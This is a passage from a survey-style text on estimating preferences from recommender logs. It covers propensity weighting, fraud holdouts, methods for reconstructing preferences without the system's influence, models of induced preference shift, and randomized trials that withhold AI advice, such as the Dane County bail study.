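Logs from ordinary recommenders often have gaps like this. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that methods relying on randomness in the log are severely biased when the log has none.

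Zhang and colleagues compared random and ordinary records for the same users in KuaiRand, the public dataset with random insertions. About 24% of the random displays were of videos that didn't appear in those users' ordinary records, so no reweighting of the ordinary records could show how people respond to those videos.

In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues at Meta (2026) measure the share of a new policy's displays for which the log provides little or no support. They prove that, with unlimited data and a good enough model, the loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimate is at most twice the largest such share among the policies compared. If that loss would be too big, they recommend a live test.

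This rule is sensible but very cautious. In the easiest simulation, the share averaged about 12%, so the bound allows a loss of at least 0.24 in the click rate, but the actual loss was zero to four decimal places. A company that followed the bound literally would send almost everything to a live test.

### Guessed propensities

A service that personalizes can also get a bad estimate by using the wrong propensities. In the example with two groups of fans, if the analyst knows only that documentaries appeared on 10% of visits and uses 0.1 for everyone, the estimate is 46 × 10/1,000 = 0.46, the raw click rate again. Self-normalizing would fix this if every propensity were wrong by the same factor, but here 0.1 is too high for one group and too low for the other.

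Companies often have to guess the probability that their system showed a given item. A system can draw a film from a distribution without calculating the film's exact probability, and that calculation can take a lot of computing when the catalog is large. In an advertising system, caching and audience targeting can also change what people see after the ranking model has run, without leaving a record.

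One way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell which policy produced a given display. If the classifier gives a 60% chance to the new policy and 20% to the current one, the display gets a weight of 3. Malmir and colleagues use this method and cap the largest weights.

Academic researchers often have only a public dataset without propensities. They usually hide some of the records and check how well each model predicts them. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) shows that this method favors models that resemble the one that collected the data. A model may predict better for the great majority of records and still score worse overall because of a few items that the original system showed very often.

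Jadidinejad and colleagues consider estimated propensities too noisy for weighting individual records, so they use them only to sort the records into groups, which limits the effect of a bad estimate. They compared the resulting rankings of models with rankings of the same models on randomly collected ratings. Their method improved the agreement over standard practice by 14% on Yahoo! data and 40% on the Coat dataset.

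### Whole lists

So far the service has filled one place at a time. If it chooses an ordered list of 5 films from 20 candidates, there are 1,860,480 possible lists. If every list is equally likely, 1,000 visits would almost certainly not include one that showed the list a new policy would choose. Any visit that did would have a weight of nearly two million.

The usual solution is to assume that a person's response to a film depends only on the film and its position, not on the rest of the list. The analyst then needs only the probability that each film was shown at each position. But the experiment with educational courses in the previous section showed that the alternatives on the screen affect choices, so this assumption reduces variance but introduces bias.

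Another way is to cap the weights. With a cap of 5, each documentary click in the original example would count for 5 instead of 10, and the estimate would fall from 0.30 to 0.15. Gilotte and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo examined one real test of a new policy in which they wanted to detect a 1% difference. The cap had to be below 100 to keep the variance low enough, but above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias.

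They also point out that capping the weights does the most damage where a new policy differs most from the old one. A company designs a new policy because it hopes people will like what the old one seldom showed, and the cap cuts the weights on the records of those rarely shown items.

Dividing by the sum of the capped weights partly corrects for the weight lost to capping, but it assumes that the capped records resemble the rest. Gilotte and colleagues give an example in which 10% of customers are registered, and a new policy raises their average value from 10 to 12. The other customers' average value stays at 1, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If capping removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the rescaled estimate is 1.8. This is below the current 1.9, so the company wrongly rejects the policy. Rescaling each group separately gives the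 correct estimate of 2.1.

### Payments that Stripe would have blocked

The payments company Stripe is a clear example of collecting records for this purpose. Its records concern fraud rather than preferences, but the selection problem is the same, because Stripe never learned whether the payments its model blocked were fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat describes a model that scores every payment and blocks those with a score above 50. A new model trained a year later performs much worse, because the most obvious frauds are missing from its training data. In the abstract for an earlier talk, Manapat says the new model will be biased toward the kinds of fraud the old one missed.

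The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked. In Manapat's example, the model scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. Stripe lets 5,000 of those through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of those 4,000 represents 20 fraudulent payments, so an estimated 80,000 of the 100,000, or 80%, are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments had low scores and got through, so the model catches about 89% of all fraud (80,000 of 90,000).

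Stripe lets through more payments with scores just above 50, where it is least sure, and hardly any with scores near 100, which are almost certainly fraud. It then weights each payment it let through by the inverse of the probability of letting it through. This gives more information than a uniform rate would for the same losses, and the company can set a monthly budget for the fraud it knowingly allows.

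A steeper curve makes the estimates less stable. If Stripe lets through 1 in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each payment let through has a weight of 10,000. In the example above, one extra legitimate payment with that weight would lower the estimated share of blocked payments that are fraudulent from 80% to about 73%. Stripe saw such jumps in its 90-day averages as single payments entered and left the window.

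*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies the same trade-off for recommenders and other systems. Showing mostly items that people respond well to reduces variance but can leave too few records of the items a future policy would choose. The best way to collect the data therefore depends on which policies the company expects to evaluate.

Manapat also warns that the events must be independent. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten more times, so Stripe should let through or block the whole session. Similarly, if the film service's 1,000 visits came from 100 people who each visited ten times, the true standard errors would probably be larger than the ones above.

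Fraud is easier to estimate in one important way, because Stripe's decision to let a payment through doesn't change whether someone stole the card. But when the film service shows Ana a documentary with a prominent picture and a predicted rating, that may well change whether she wants to watch it.

### Recording what the system nearly showed

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need the full propensity. For each visit, the service records the item it showed, at least one item it could have shown but didn't, and the ratio of their probabilities.

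Suppose the recommender picks two films for each visitor and chooses between them with a fair coin. The table gives invented results for 1,000 visits.

| Pair of films | Documentary shown | Clicks | Comedy shown | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two comedies | 0 | – | 600 | 120 |
| Two documentaries | 200 | 100 | 0 | – |
| One of each | 100 | 30 | 100 | 22 |

Across all visits, people clicked on 43% of documentaries and 20% of comedies. Most of that gap arises because the recommender picked two documentaries for people who love them. Athey and colleagues would use only the last row, where chance alone decided what each person saw and the gap is 8 percentage points.

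The analyst needs no information about the visitors, because each visitor had the same chance of getting either film as everyone else in the row, whatever hidden trait led the recommender to pick a mixed pair for them. If the coin is biased, the analyst weights each record by the inverse of the probability that the coin would pick the film shown over the other film in the pair.

This approach suits systems whose output is nearly unique each time, such as chatbots. An analyst can ask a language model for two answers to the same question, which doubles the computation, then show one at random and compare answers with and without some feature. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the analyst can rerun it several times on the same question and count how often the feature appears. Rerunning the system is harder with recommenders, because companies update them so often that the old version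 may no longer exist.

The alternative must have had a real chance of appearing. If the recommender always shows its first choice and only records its second, the comparison fails. Athey and colleagues suggest checking that, among visits where repeated runs of the recommender produce a documentary 70% of the time, about 70% of people actually saw one.

The result is also limited as evidence of people's preferences. It covers only people for whom the system could have picked either a comedy or a documentary, and Ana's recommender may never pick a documentary for her. It also measures the effect of the particular documentaries this system recommends, so if they tend to be longer or older than the comedies, the 8 points include the effects of length and age.

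### How well the estimates predict live tests

The real test of a prediction from logged data is a live experiment. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a general primer, notes that comparisons on stored data often correlate weakly or not at all with live ones. That statement covers all offline tests, including the many that ignore propensities.

Gilotte and colleagues provide the best evidence on weighted estimates. They used data from 39 live tests on a large commercial recommender, covering a few hundred billion recommendations. The data included logged probabilities for the lists the recommender showed. They left out uncapped weighting because its margins of error were too wide to support any decision. The table shows how four capped versions performed.

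| Method | Correlation with live results | Predicted gains that were real | Real gains missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Rescaled overall | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Rescaled by group | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Rescaled for each display | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Even with the best method, 44% of the predicted gains were not real. But it missed only 16% of the real ones, which makes it a decent filter for choosing what to test live. Gilotte and colleagues care more about missed gains, since a false alarm wastes a few weeks of testing, while a company may never discover an improvement that it wrongly rejects. With only 39 tests, all of these figures are rough. (The live results contain noise too, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect method.)

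Malmir and colleagues compared estimates with a live test of six ad-ranking policies, one in current use and five candidates. They repeated the analysis on 50 random subsamples and counted how often each method picked the best candidate, which guessing would do 20% of the time. Weighting picked it 24% of the time, the best direct method 40% and the best doubly robust method 44%. They had no logged propensities and used the classifier's estimates instead, so this isn't a fair test of weighting with known propensities.

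Weighting was much better at estimating the policies' click rates than at ranking the policies. Its average error was 4.1%, compared with about 2% for the doubly robust methods and 12% to 14% for the direct methods. The direct methods ranked the policies better, probably because they made similar errors for all of them.

The candidates were also nearly tied. Under the best direct method, the leader was only 0.15% ahead of the runner-up on average, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. An estimate with an error of 2% can identify a bad policy, but it can't reliably separate two good ones. The subsamples all come from one experiment, so the difference between 40% and 44% means little.

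Live tests therefore remain necessary, but logged-data methods can make them more efficient. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) calls live testing the gold standard and uses weighting to reduce a test's errors when the two policies being compared often make the same choices.

### Influence that is already in the response

All of these methods correct for which items the system showed. They don't change the responses, so any influence already in a response remains.

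In the earlier example, anchoring on a displayed rating of 4 stars raised a documentary's average rating from 3 to 3.35. Weighting can correct for documentary fans being more likely to see it, but if every kind of viewer gives an average of 3.35, every weighted average will also be 3.35. More data will shrink the margin of error, but it won't bring the estimate closer to 3.

The service could fix this by also randomizing whether it shows the predicted rating. If it hid the prediction on a random tenth of displays and recorded when it did so, analysts could treat "documentary without a predicted rating" as a separate item and estimate how people would rate it if nobody saw a prediction.

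The estimate of 0.30 for documentaries is a kind of Y(1), the response with a recommendation. Gilotte and colleagues describe a recommendation as "an unsolicited attempt to influence a user with a pre-existing intent", and their method predicts how well such attempts will work. To estimate Y(0), the response without a recommendation, the log must include visits on which the service withheld the recommendation with a known probability, as Spotify did in its holdbacks.

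Preference shift is harder to handle because it doesn't come from a label that could be hidden. If Ana would have clicked on half of the documentaries she saw when she joined, but clicks on one in ten after her year of comedies, the weighted estimate will approach 0.10 as new records accumulate. Recovering the original 0.50 would require records from before the comedies or a model of how they changed her preferences.

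The problem also affects predictions about the future. Malmir and colleagues assume that a person responds to a given ad in the same way whichever policy is in use. This assumption is reasonable for one evening, but if the film service switched entirely to documentaries, people might tire of them or come to like them more, and the click rate could end up far from 0.30.

If an estimate from logged data agrees with a live test, that is no evidence against any of this. People in both arms of the test have usually used the old system already, and most tests end after a few weeks, before the new system has had much time to change them.

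## Reconstructing preferences as they would have been without the system

Reweighting logged data leaves the responses themselves unchanged, so some researchers try to estimate the system's influence on those responses and subtract it. If this worked, a company could clean the records it already has without withholding recommendations from anyone. But ordinary records aren't enough to determine what would have happened without the system, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved for medical risk scores, so any method of this kind also has to rely on assumptions.

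### Subtracting an anchor

Anchoring looks like the easiest influence to subtract, because a service knows which prediction it displayed. In the documentary example, viewers who would have given 3 stars saw a prediction of 4 and gave 3.35. Suppose everyone moves 35% of the way from their unaided rating, u, toward the displayed prediction, d. Their rating is then r = u + 0.35(d − u), and the service can solve for u:

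u = (r − 0.35d) / 0.65

With r = 3.35 and d = 4, this gives 3, the right answer.

Now suppose that 35% is only an average. Ana ignores the prediction and gives 3 stars, while Ben moves 70% of the way toward it and gives 3.7. The formula changes Ana's rating to 2.46 and Ben's to 3.54. Their average is still right, but Ana's rating, which was accurate before the correction, is now too low.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) tested an algorithm that adjusts ratings after people give them and found this approach "very problematic", most likely because anchoring differs so much between users and between items. It therefore stresses preventing the bias when people give their ratings. Adomavicius and colleagues later wrote that some corrections show promise. Their example assumes that people move toward earlier ratings close to an item's real quality and away from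 ratings far from it. This improved predictions of people's ratings, but those ratings were open to the same influence, so better predictions don't show that the method recovered anyone's unaided opinion.

### Undoing the loop in a table of ratings

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, attempt something more ambitious. They start from a single table of users' ratings, with no dates, no propensities and no record of what the system recommended. From this they try to recover the table that would exist if there had been no recommender. They assume that

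R_obs = R_true + H ⊙ (R_obs S)

S measures how similarly people rate each pair of items, so R_obs S is what a simple recommender would predict from the current ratings. H is 1 where a user followed a recommendation and agreed with it, and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. R_obs appears on both sides of the equation because ratings the recommender caused go into its next predictions.

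Finding out H would require interviewing the users, so Sinha and colleagues replace it with a single number, α, between 0 and 1, for the strength of the feedback. They also assume that the true and observed tables have about the same average rating for each user and about the same overall size for each item. After adjusting for those, they use a standard technique, the singular value decomposition, to break the table into patterns. One pattern might be that people who rate one comedy highly also rate other comedies highly. Each pattern has a strength, σ, and each round of the loop adds to it:

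σ_obs = σ + ασ³ + α²σ⁵ + … = σ / (1 − ασ²)

With α = 1, a weak pattern of strength 0.1 grows only to 0.101, but a strong one of 0.9 grows to 4.74. Solving the equation for σ undoes the loop:

σ = −1/(2ασ_obs) + √(1/(4α²σ_obs²) + 1/α)

The method keeps the patterns and shrinks the strong ones the most.

How much it shrinks them depends on α, which can't be determined from the ratings because any table of ratings fits the equation for any value of α. Suppose the observed strengths are 2 for a comedy pattern and 0.67 for a documentary pattern.

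| α | Comedy pattern | Documentary pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.6 |

If there was no feedback, the first row is right, and using α = 1 would remove part of people's real taste for comedy. Sinha and colleagues use α = 1 for all their real data because it represents strong feedback and makes recommended items stand out most.

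The true table never changes in this model, so the model cannot represent preference shift. The table also includes any influence from friends and advertisements. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and call the true table a "convenient fiction".

They first tested the method on 1,000 simulated users and 100 items, after ten rounds of a recommender based on similarity between items. The method was good at telling recommended ratings from original ones. This is encouraging, but the simulated recommender closely resembled the kind that the method assumes.

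For real data, the method calculates the share of ratings that seem to show a recommender's influence. Without that influence, an item's observed and reconstructed ratings should lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other, so the method flags the ratings that depart from it.

| Dataset | Feedback | Ratings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes, two datasets) | None | 4–5% |
| MusicLab, "weak" version | None | 11% |
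| MusicLab, "strong" version | Users saw download counts | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens (films, three datasets) | Recommender | 28–38% |

MusicLab provides the fairest comparison, because both versions had 48 songs and about 7,000 users. The score was higher where people saw download counts, as it should be, but the method also flagged 11% of ratings in the version without the counts. Jester and Netflix differ in much more than the presence of a recommender, since Jester has 100 to 140 jokes and Netflix has nearly 17,000 films and shows.

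The method can also mistake shared tastes for a recommender's influence. Indian films on Netflix tended to score high for recommender influence, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that immigrants were using the recommender to find films from home. That may be so, but people who love Indian films would rate many of the same ones highly without any recommender. The researchers were surprised that wine and beer reviews scored higher than food reviews, and suspect that common features, such as a wine's age, were responsible.

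The results from Sinha and colleagues support the claim that their method can point to datasets and items where feedback was probably strong. They do not establish the paper's broader conclusion that a single snapshot is enough to recover people's "intrinsic" preferences, because none of the real datasets included uninfluenced ratings from the same people against which to check the reconstructed ones.

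### Separating the old recommender from the user

Xu, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Separating and Learning Latent Confounders to Enhancing User Preferences Modeling*, could check their method against people's stated preferences. They used a dataset called Reasoner, in which 1,000 people rated items and also said whether they really liked them. The two often disagreed, and people said they liked many items with low ratings. Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to split the ratings into a part that depends on the user and a part that doesn't, and treated the second part as the influence of the old recommender and other hidden causes. Their method predicted the stated likes better than the eight alternatives they tried.

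The split assumes that the old recommender's influence is independent of the user. This is reasonable for a promotion that everyone sees, but a personalized recommender shows Ana comedies because of what it has recorded about her. That part of its influence will look like her taste. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is only partial and found that correcting too strongly made predictions worse, because it also removed some real preferences.

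Krauth and colleagues aim to estimate how a person would rate an item if the system recommended it. They adjust for the recommender's predictions about each user, so the company must have stored those predictions. Like propensity weighting, this method does not remove the effect of earlier shifts in preferences from the estimate.

### Learning how preferences change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to model preference shift itself. Their method learns from histories of what a system showed and what people chose:

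1. A neural network uses a person's history to estimate their current preferences.
2. A formula called the *choice model* converts those preferences into a probability of choosing each item on the next list.
3. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities match the choices that people made.

The film service could then simulate a new recommender before launching it. The network estimates Ana's tastes, the new recommender makes a list, and the choice model picks something from it. The simulation adds the list and the choice to her history and repeats the process. The service can average many runs to estimate how her tastes would change over time.

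This path starts from Ana as she is today, after a year of comedies. To estimate what she would want if she had used a different recommender from the beginning, another network uses her later choices to infer her tastes when she joined, and the simulation runs forward from there. Carroll and colleagues found these estimates somewhat less accurate than ordinary predictions of a person's next preferences.

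They also wanted to judge whether a shift was a problem. People's tastes change anyway, so it would be wrong to treat every change as harm. Ideally, they would compare a person's tastes with those the person would develop with access to all content and the ability to take it in. Nobody can observe those tastes, so they instead use the tastes the person would develop with a recommender that shows items at random. They call the changes that happen with this recommender *natural preference shifts*.

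The distance between the two paths is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜⁿᵃᵗ]

Here xₜ is the item the person chooses at step t under the real recommender, uₜ is their preferences at that point, and uₜⁿᵃᵗ is the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. The product x·u is the value of the item to someone with those preferences, and E is the average over possible histories. D measures how much more people value their choices with the tastes they developed under the recommender than they would with their natural tastes. Suppose Ana chooses ten comedies. If each is worth 0.9 to her now and would have been worth 0.4 if her recommendations had been random, D is 5.

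D counts only the things a person chose. If a year of comedies left Ana's enjoyment of comedy unchanged but destroyed her interest in documentaries, she would choose only comedies. Both versions of her would value those comedies equally, so D would be zero.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users because they needed to know the true preferences. They arranged kinds of content around a circle and gave each user a favorite point on it. Users' tastes drifted toward whatever they expected to enjoy, given what had recently appeared in their feeds. Users at two places on the circle chose more predictably and were therefore easier to satisfy, so a recommender could gain by moving others there.

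The table compares a short-sighted recommender, which maximizes the value of the next choice, with two that maximize the total value over ten steps. One of these two also had to choose items that would suit the user's initial and natural tastes. The last row shows the first row minus the third.

| Value of the chosen items | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
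| By current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |
| Distance D from natural tastes | 3.70 | 8.58 | 0.71 |

On the sum, the long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than the penalized one. These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum. It is more informative that the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving people to tastes they would not otherwise have had. Avoiding this lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

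Those figures use the simulated users' true preferences. The learned model ranked the recommenders in the same order but overrated the unpenalized one. It estimated the value of that recommender's choices, judged by natural tastes, at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. A company relying on the learned model could therefore badly underestimate a harmful shift.

### Whether a random feed can stand in for no recommender

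A random feed also changes people, so "natural" preferences here are free of a recommender's choices but still influenced by the feed. In the simulation, the random feed moved users' tastes toward one of the two easy-to-satisfy places, while the long-horizon recommender moved them toward the other.

The films in a random feed still come from a catalog that the service may have bought to suit its recommender. And people without a recommender don't watch films at random. They search, ask friends and return to directors they like. The simulated users had to choose something from every list, but a real person with a random feed might leave.

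A company would also find the random path hard to estimate. In the simulation, about 40% of the lists in the training data were exactly what the random recommender would show, so the model had plenty of relevant examples. But a service that inserts one random film in a hundred has no record of how tastes develop over a year of nothing but random films. For most purposes a permanent holdout with a plain catalog seems a better baseline, because the service can observe it.

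### When the link between preference and choice is wrong

The choice model matters because the network learns preferences only from choices. In the usual formula, the odds of choosing a comedy over a documentary are e^(βg), where g is how much more the person likes the comedy and β is how consistently they choose what they like.

Suppose Ana chooses the comedy 80% of the time when she joins and 95% of the time a year later. The odds rise from 4 to 19, so βg rises from 1.39 to 2.94. The records would be the same whether β stayed at 1 and her liking for comedies over documentaries more than doubled, or g stayed at 1.39 and β rose to 2.12, which would mean her tastes hadn't changed and she had only become more consistent.

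When Carroll and colleagues tested their method with the wrong values of β, its estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, though larger errors in β made them worse. They suggest trying several choice models and keeping the one that best predicts people's choices. This is sensible when the models' predictions differ, but here both explanations predict that Ana will choose the comedy 95% of the time. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce identical choices. This ambiguity caused little trouble in their simulation, where the form they assumed for preferences suited the simulated users, but nobody knows the right form for real people.

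### Evidence from real people

There seems to be little evidence on whether such models work for real people. Two papers from 2026 use real records but don't answer the question. One of them, *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past*, estimates how much people like a film genre from how often they chose it before, and leaves preferences that change over time to future work.

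*MEMOIR* (2026) does measure change, using Amazon reviews. It tracks shifts in the categories people review, changes in their average ratings, and the share of items that are new to them. It concludes that changing preferences are the dominant pattern. But what people buy also depends on what Amazon shows them. And since people rarely review the same product twice, the share of new items would be high even if tastes never changed.

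A holdout would allow a much better test. The film service could train the model on subscribers who get recommendations, use it to predict what new subscribers would choose after a year with the plain catalog, and compare the predictions with the choices of people in the holdout. A close match would show that the model can predict how people behave without recommendations. It wouldn't prove that the model has their preferences right, as Ana's two explanations show.

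### Limiting how far a system may move preferences

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose capping a system's influence on preferences. They accept that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and object mainly to large or rapid changes that the system drives. If θₜ is a person's preferences at time t, the influence of a system π is its distance from a baseline π₀:

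Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

The system must keep Δ(t) below a maximum, δ, at every step and keep its sum over all steps within a budget, B.

Suppose Ana would choose comedies 50% of the time under the baseline. The film service sets δ at 10 percentage points and B at 60, and checks every week. A recommender could raise her share of comedies to 60% in the first week and hold it there. This would use up the budget in six weeks, even though her tastes moved only once. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so the whole 10-point move can happen at once. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap changes from one week to the next.

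The formula also averages a person's possible futures before measuring the distance. A system that was equally likely to push someone to the far left or the far right could leave the average in the center, and Δ would be zero. Measuring the distance for each possible future and then averaging would detect these shifts.

Kanwal and Tran argue that the right baseline depends on context. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, but for an educational one they suggest a comparison with a human tutor, who also changes what students care about. They add that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction. Under that baseline, helping someone lose interest in gambling would use up the system's budget for changing preferences.

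Whether a system passes can depend on the baseline. In the earlier spillover example, the recommender raised comedy's share of viewing by 10 percentage points compared with the holdout, but by 25 compared with a service that had never had a recommender. If the cap were 15 points, the recommender would pass only when compared with the holdout.

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and both limits open, and report no experiments. But they suggest comparing what people would choose in one fixed situation, which avoids having to estimate hidden preferences. The film service could show the same list of films, without predicted ratings, to random samples of its ordinary subscribers and of a holdout that began at sign-up. The service wouldn't have to model how Ana's tastes had changed, though dropout and spillover could still distort the comparison.

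## Having people decide before AI advice, or without it

Instead of reconstructing what Ana would have wanted, a service can ask her before its system has a chance to influence the answer. An *unassisted decision* is one that a person makes without having seen AI advice on that case. Three protocols produce such decisions, and each leaves a different record:

- The person answers first and sees the advice afterward. The service gets two answers to the same question, so it can see how far this particular person moved.
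- Chance decides, case by case, whether the person sees the advice. The service gets one answer per case, and the difference between the two groups of cases is the average effect of the advice.
- The person works without AI for a set period, such as alternate days or three months. The service learns how people decide when no advice is coming at all.

The protocols used in courts and hospitals to compare answers given with and without advice can also be used to study what people want, because the comparison doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. The findings about accuracy from those settings don't carry over.

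### Answering first

Suppose the film service shows Ana the poster for a documentary and asks how many stars she expects to give it. She says 3. The service then shows her its own prediction of 4 and asks again, and she says 3.4. Her first answer was not anchored on the prediction. But people sometimes change an answer just because they are asked twice, so the prediction may not have caused the whole 0.4-star increase. To separate the two effects, the service also needs to ask twice about some films without showing anything in between.

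MovieLens, a free film-recommendation site run by a university research group, has done an experiment of this kind. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) describe the plan in *The Value of Recommender Systems*. For each participant, they took the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings, put them in groups of three with similar predictions, and randomly assigned one film from each group to each of three sets. The site would neither recommend nor ask about films in the first set, would only ask about those in the second, and would both recommend and ask about those in the third.

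When participants logged in, the site showed them a survey of ten films, at most once a day. For each film they hadn't seen, they predicted from the poster how they would rate it and said how certain they were. The survey hid the site's prediction. Participants reached the home page, with its row of eight recommended films, only after the survey. Some films came up again in the next survey, so the researchers could compare changes in expectations for recommended films with changes for films the site had only asked about.

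*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022) reports that over six months, more than 1,000 participants watched about 1.2% of the films in the first set, 1.4% of those in the second and 3.0% of those in the third. So they watched about 30 of every 1,000 recommended films. They would have watched 12 of those anyway, and they watched 2 because of the survey question and 16 because of the recommendation. Asking Ana about a documentary therefore makes her slightly more likely to watch it, although the question contains no advice.

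When participants were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expected rating toward the site's prediction. The shift may be larger than measured, because anyone the recommendation persuaded to watch the film right away had no second expectation to report.

Even the first answers weren't completely free of AI influence. Participants were established members who had each rated more than 100 films, and the 750 films were those the site had been most likely to recommend to them before the experiment. Hovering over a title also showed its predicted rating, so many participants had probably already seen some of the predictions. Aridor and colleagues also found evidence that watching one film affected what people expected of similar ones. A recommendation that leads Ana to watch one nature documentary can therefore influence her next "unassisted" answer about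 another.

MovieLens later put the same kind of question on its home page. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how well members' answers predicted their opinions of the films after seeing them. It used 551 guesses from 277 members who rated the film at least a day after guessing. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding the guesses to all the information the recommenders used reduced the squared error of the predictions by 26%.

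A member who guesses 4 stars may later give 4 to be consistent, which would make the guess look more accurate than it was. Chen and colleagues checked this with films that members had rated years earlier and then reported as unseen. These guesses came after the ratings, so they couldn't have influenced them, and the correlation was still 0.67, although some members may have been helped by half remembering the film. On these old and heavily rated films, however, the machines did as well as the members or better. The trained recommenders were also statistically indistinguishable from members at ranking a member's films. For the rating of a specific film, though, people's answers seem to contain information that the recommender doesn't have, so they are useful for more than checking its data.

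An answer given before seeing AI advice is of little use if the person doesn't take it seriously. Radiologists who use detection software as a "second reader" examine the scan themselves before they turn on the software's marks, but they may look less carefully if they know that help is coming. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography study in which physicians became significantly worse at detection when they expected AI support.

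An experimenter can pay a radiologist for correct first answers, but no one can check Ana's answer about what she wants against a correct one. The service could still make her answer matter by sometimes acting on it. For example, on one evening in five, it could start the film she chose before seeing any recommendations.

### Displays that weaken anchoring

A service that shows a predicted rating beside each title can't get Ana's rating before she sees the prediction, because she has to watch the film first. But it can change how it displays the prediction. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a test of seven displays, all related to designs in use. None removed anchoring, but graphical displays produced less of it than equivalent numbers when people answered on the usual scale of 1 to 5 stars.

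The main reason seems to be that the prediction and the answer no longer share a format. Someone who sees "4.0" before choosing a number from 1 to 5 can just repeat it, but they have to convert a partly filled bar into a number. The bias was larger when the two formats matched. There was weaker evidence that people also process pictures differently from numbers. Netflix now shows a "percent match" and asks for a thumbs up or down, so the formats differ, but Adomavicius and colleagues leave the effect of this design to future research.

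Researchers compared ranked lists labeled as top recommendations with unlabeled ones, all without predicted ratings, and found no detectable effect on later ratings. When the lists also showed predicted ratings, the usual bias returned. Leaving out predicted ratings is therefore the most promising design, and a service that relies on ranking loses little by doing so. This design doesn't reduce selection, though, since Ana still mostly rates films that the list led her to watch.

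### Withholding advice on random cases

The clearest example of random withholding comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for one of the two options.

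Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report early data from a randomized trial of this system. Clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. In the first 1,891 cases, the printout seemed to make almost no difference. The judge chose signature bonds 74.8% of the time without it and 74.4% with it.

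*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision in a slightly updated version of these data with the recommendation for that case. The table gives the share of cases in which the judge required cash bail.

| Recommendation | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
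| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

The printout moved the judge toward the recommendation in both kinds of case, and the two shifts almost canceled out in the total. Agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), from 69.9% to 75.5%. An analyst with only the printout cases would see 75.5% agreement and couldn't tell that the judge would have agreed about 70% of the time without the printout.

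The trial could reveal this only because the clerks calculated and stored the recommendation even when they withheld it. A film service that hides predicted ratings at random should also store the predictions it hides. If it compares only the overall averages, high predictions that pull ratings up and low predictions that pull them down could cancel out, and it would wrongly conclude there was no anchoring.

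The final results were similar (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 58% got a signature bond when the printout was withheld and 45% when it was available. But new crime, missed court dates and days in jail before trial did not change significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

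Whether someone will miss a court date is a factual question, but how much risk justifies keeping a person in jail depends on the judge's values. The trial can't distinguish a printout's effect on the judge's estimate of the risk from its effect on how much risk the judge will tolerate. A change in tolerance would be closer to the concern for a film service, which is influence on what people want.

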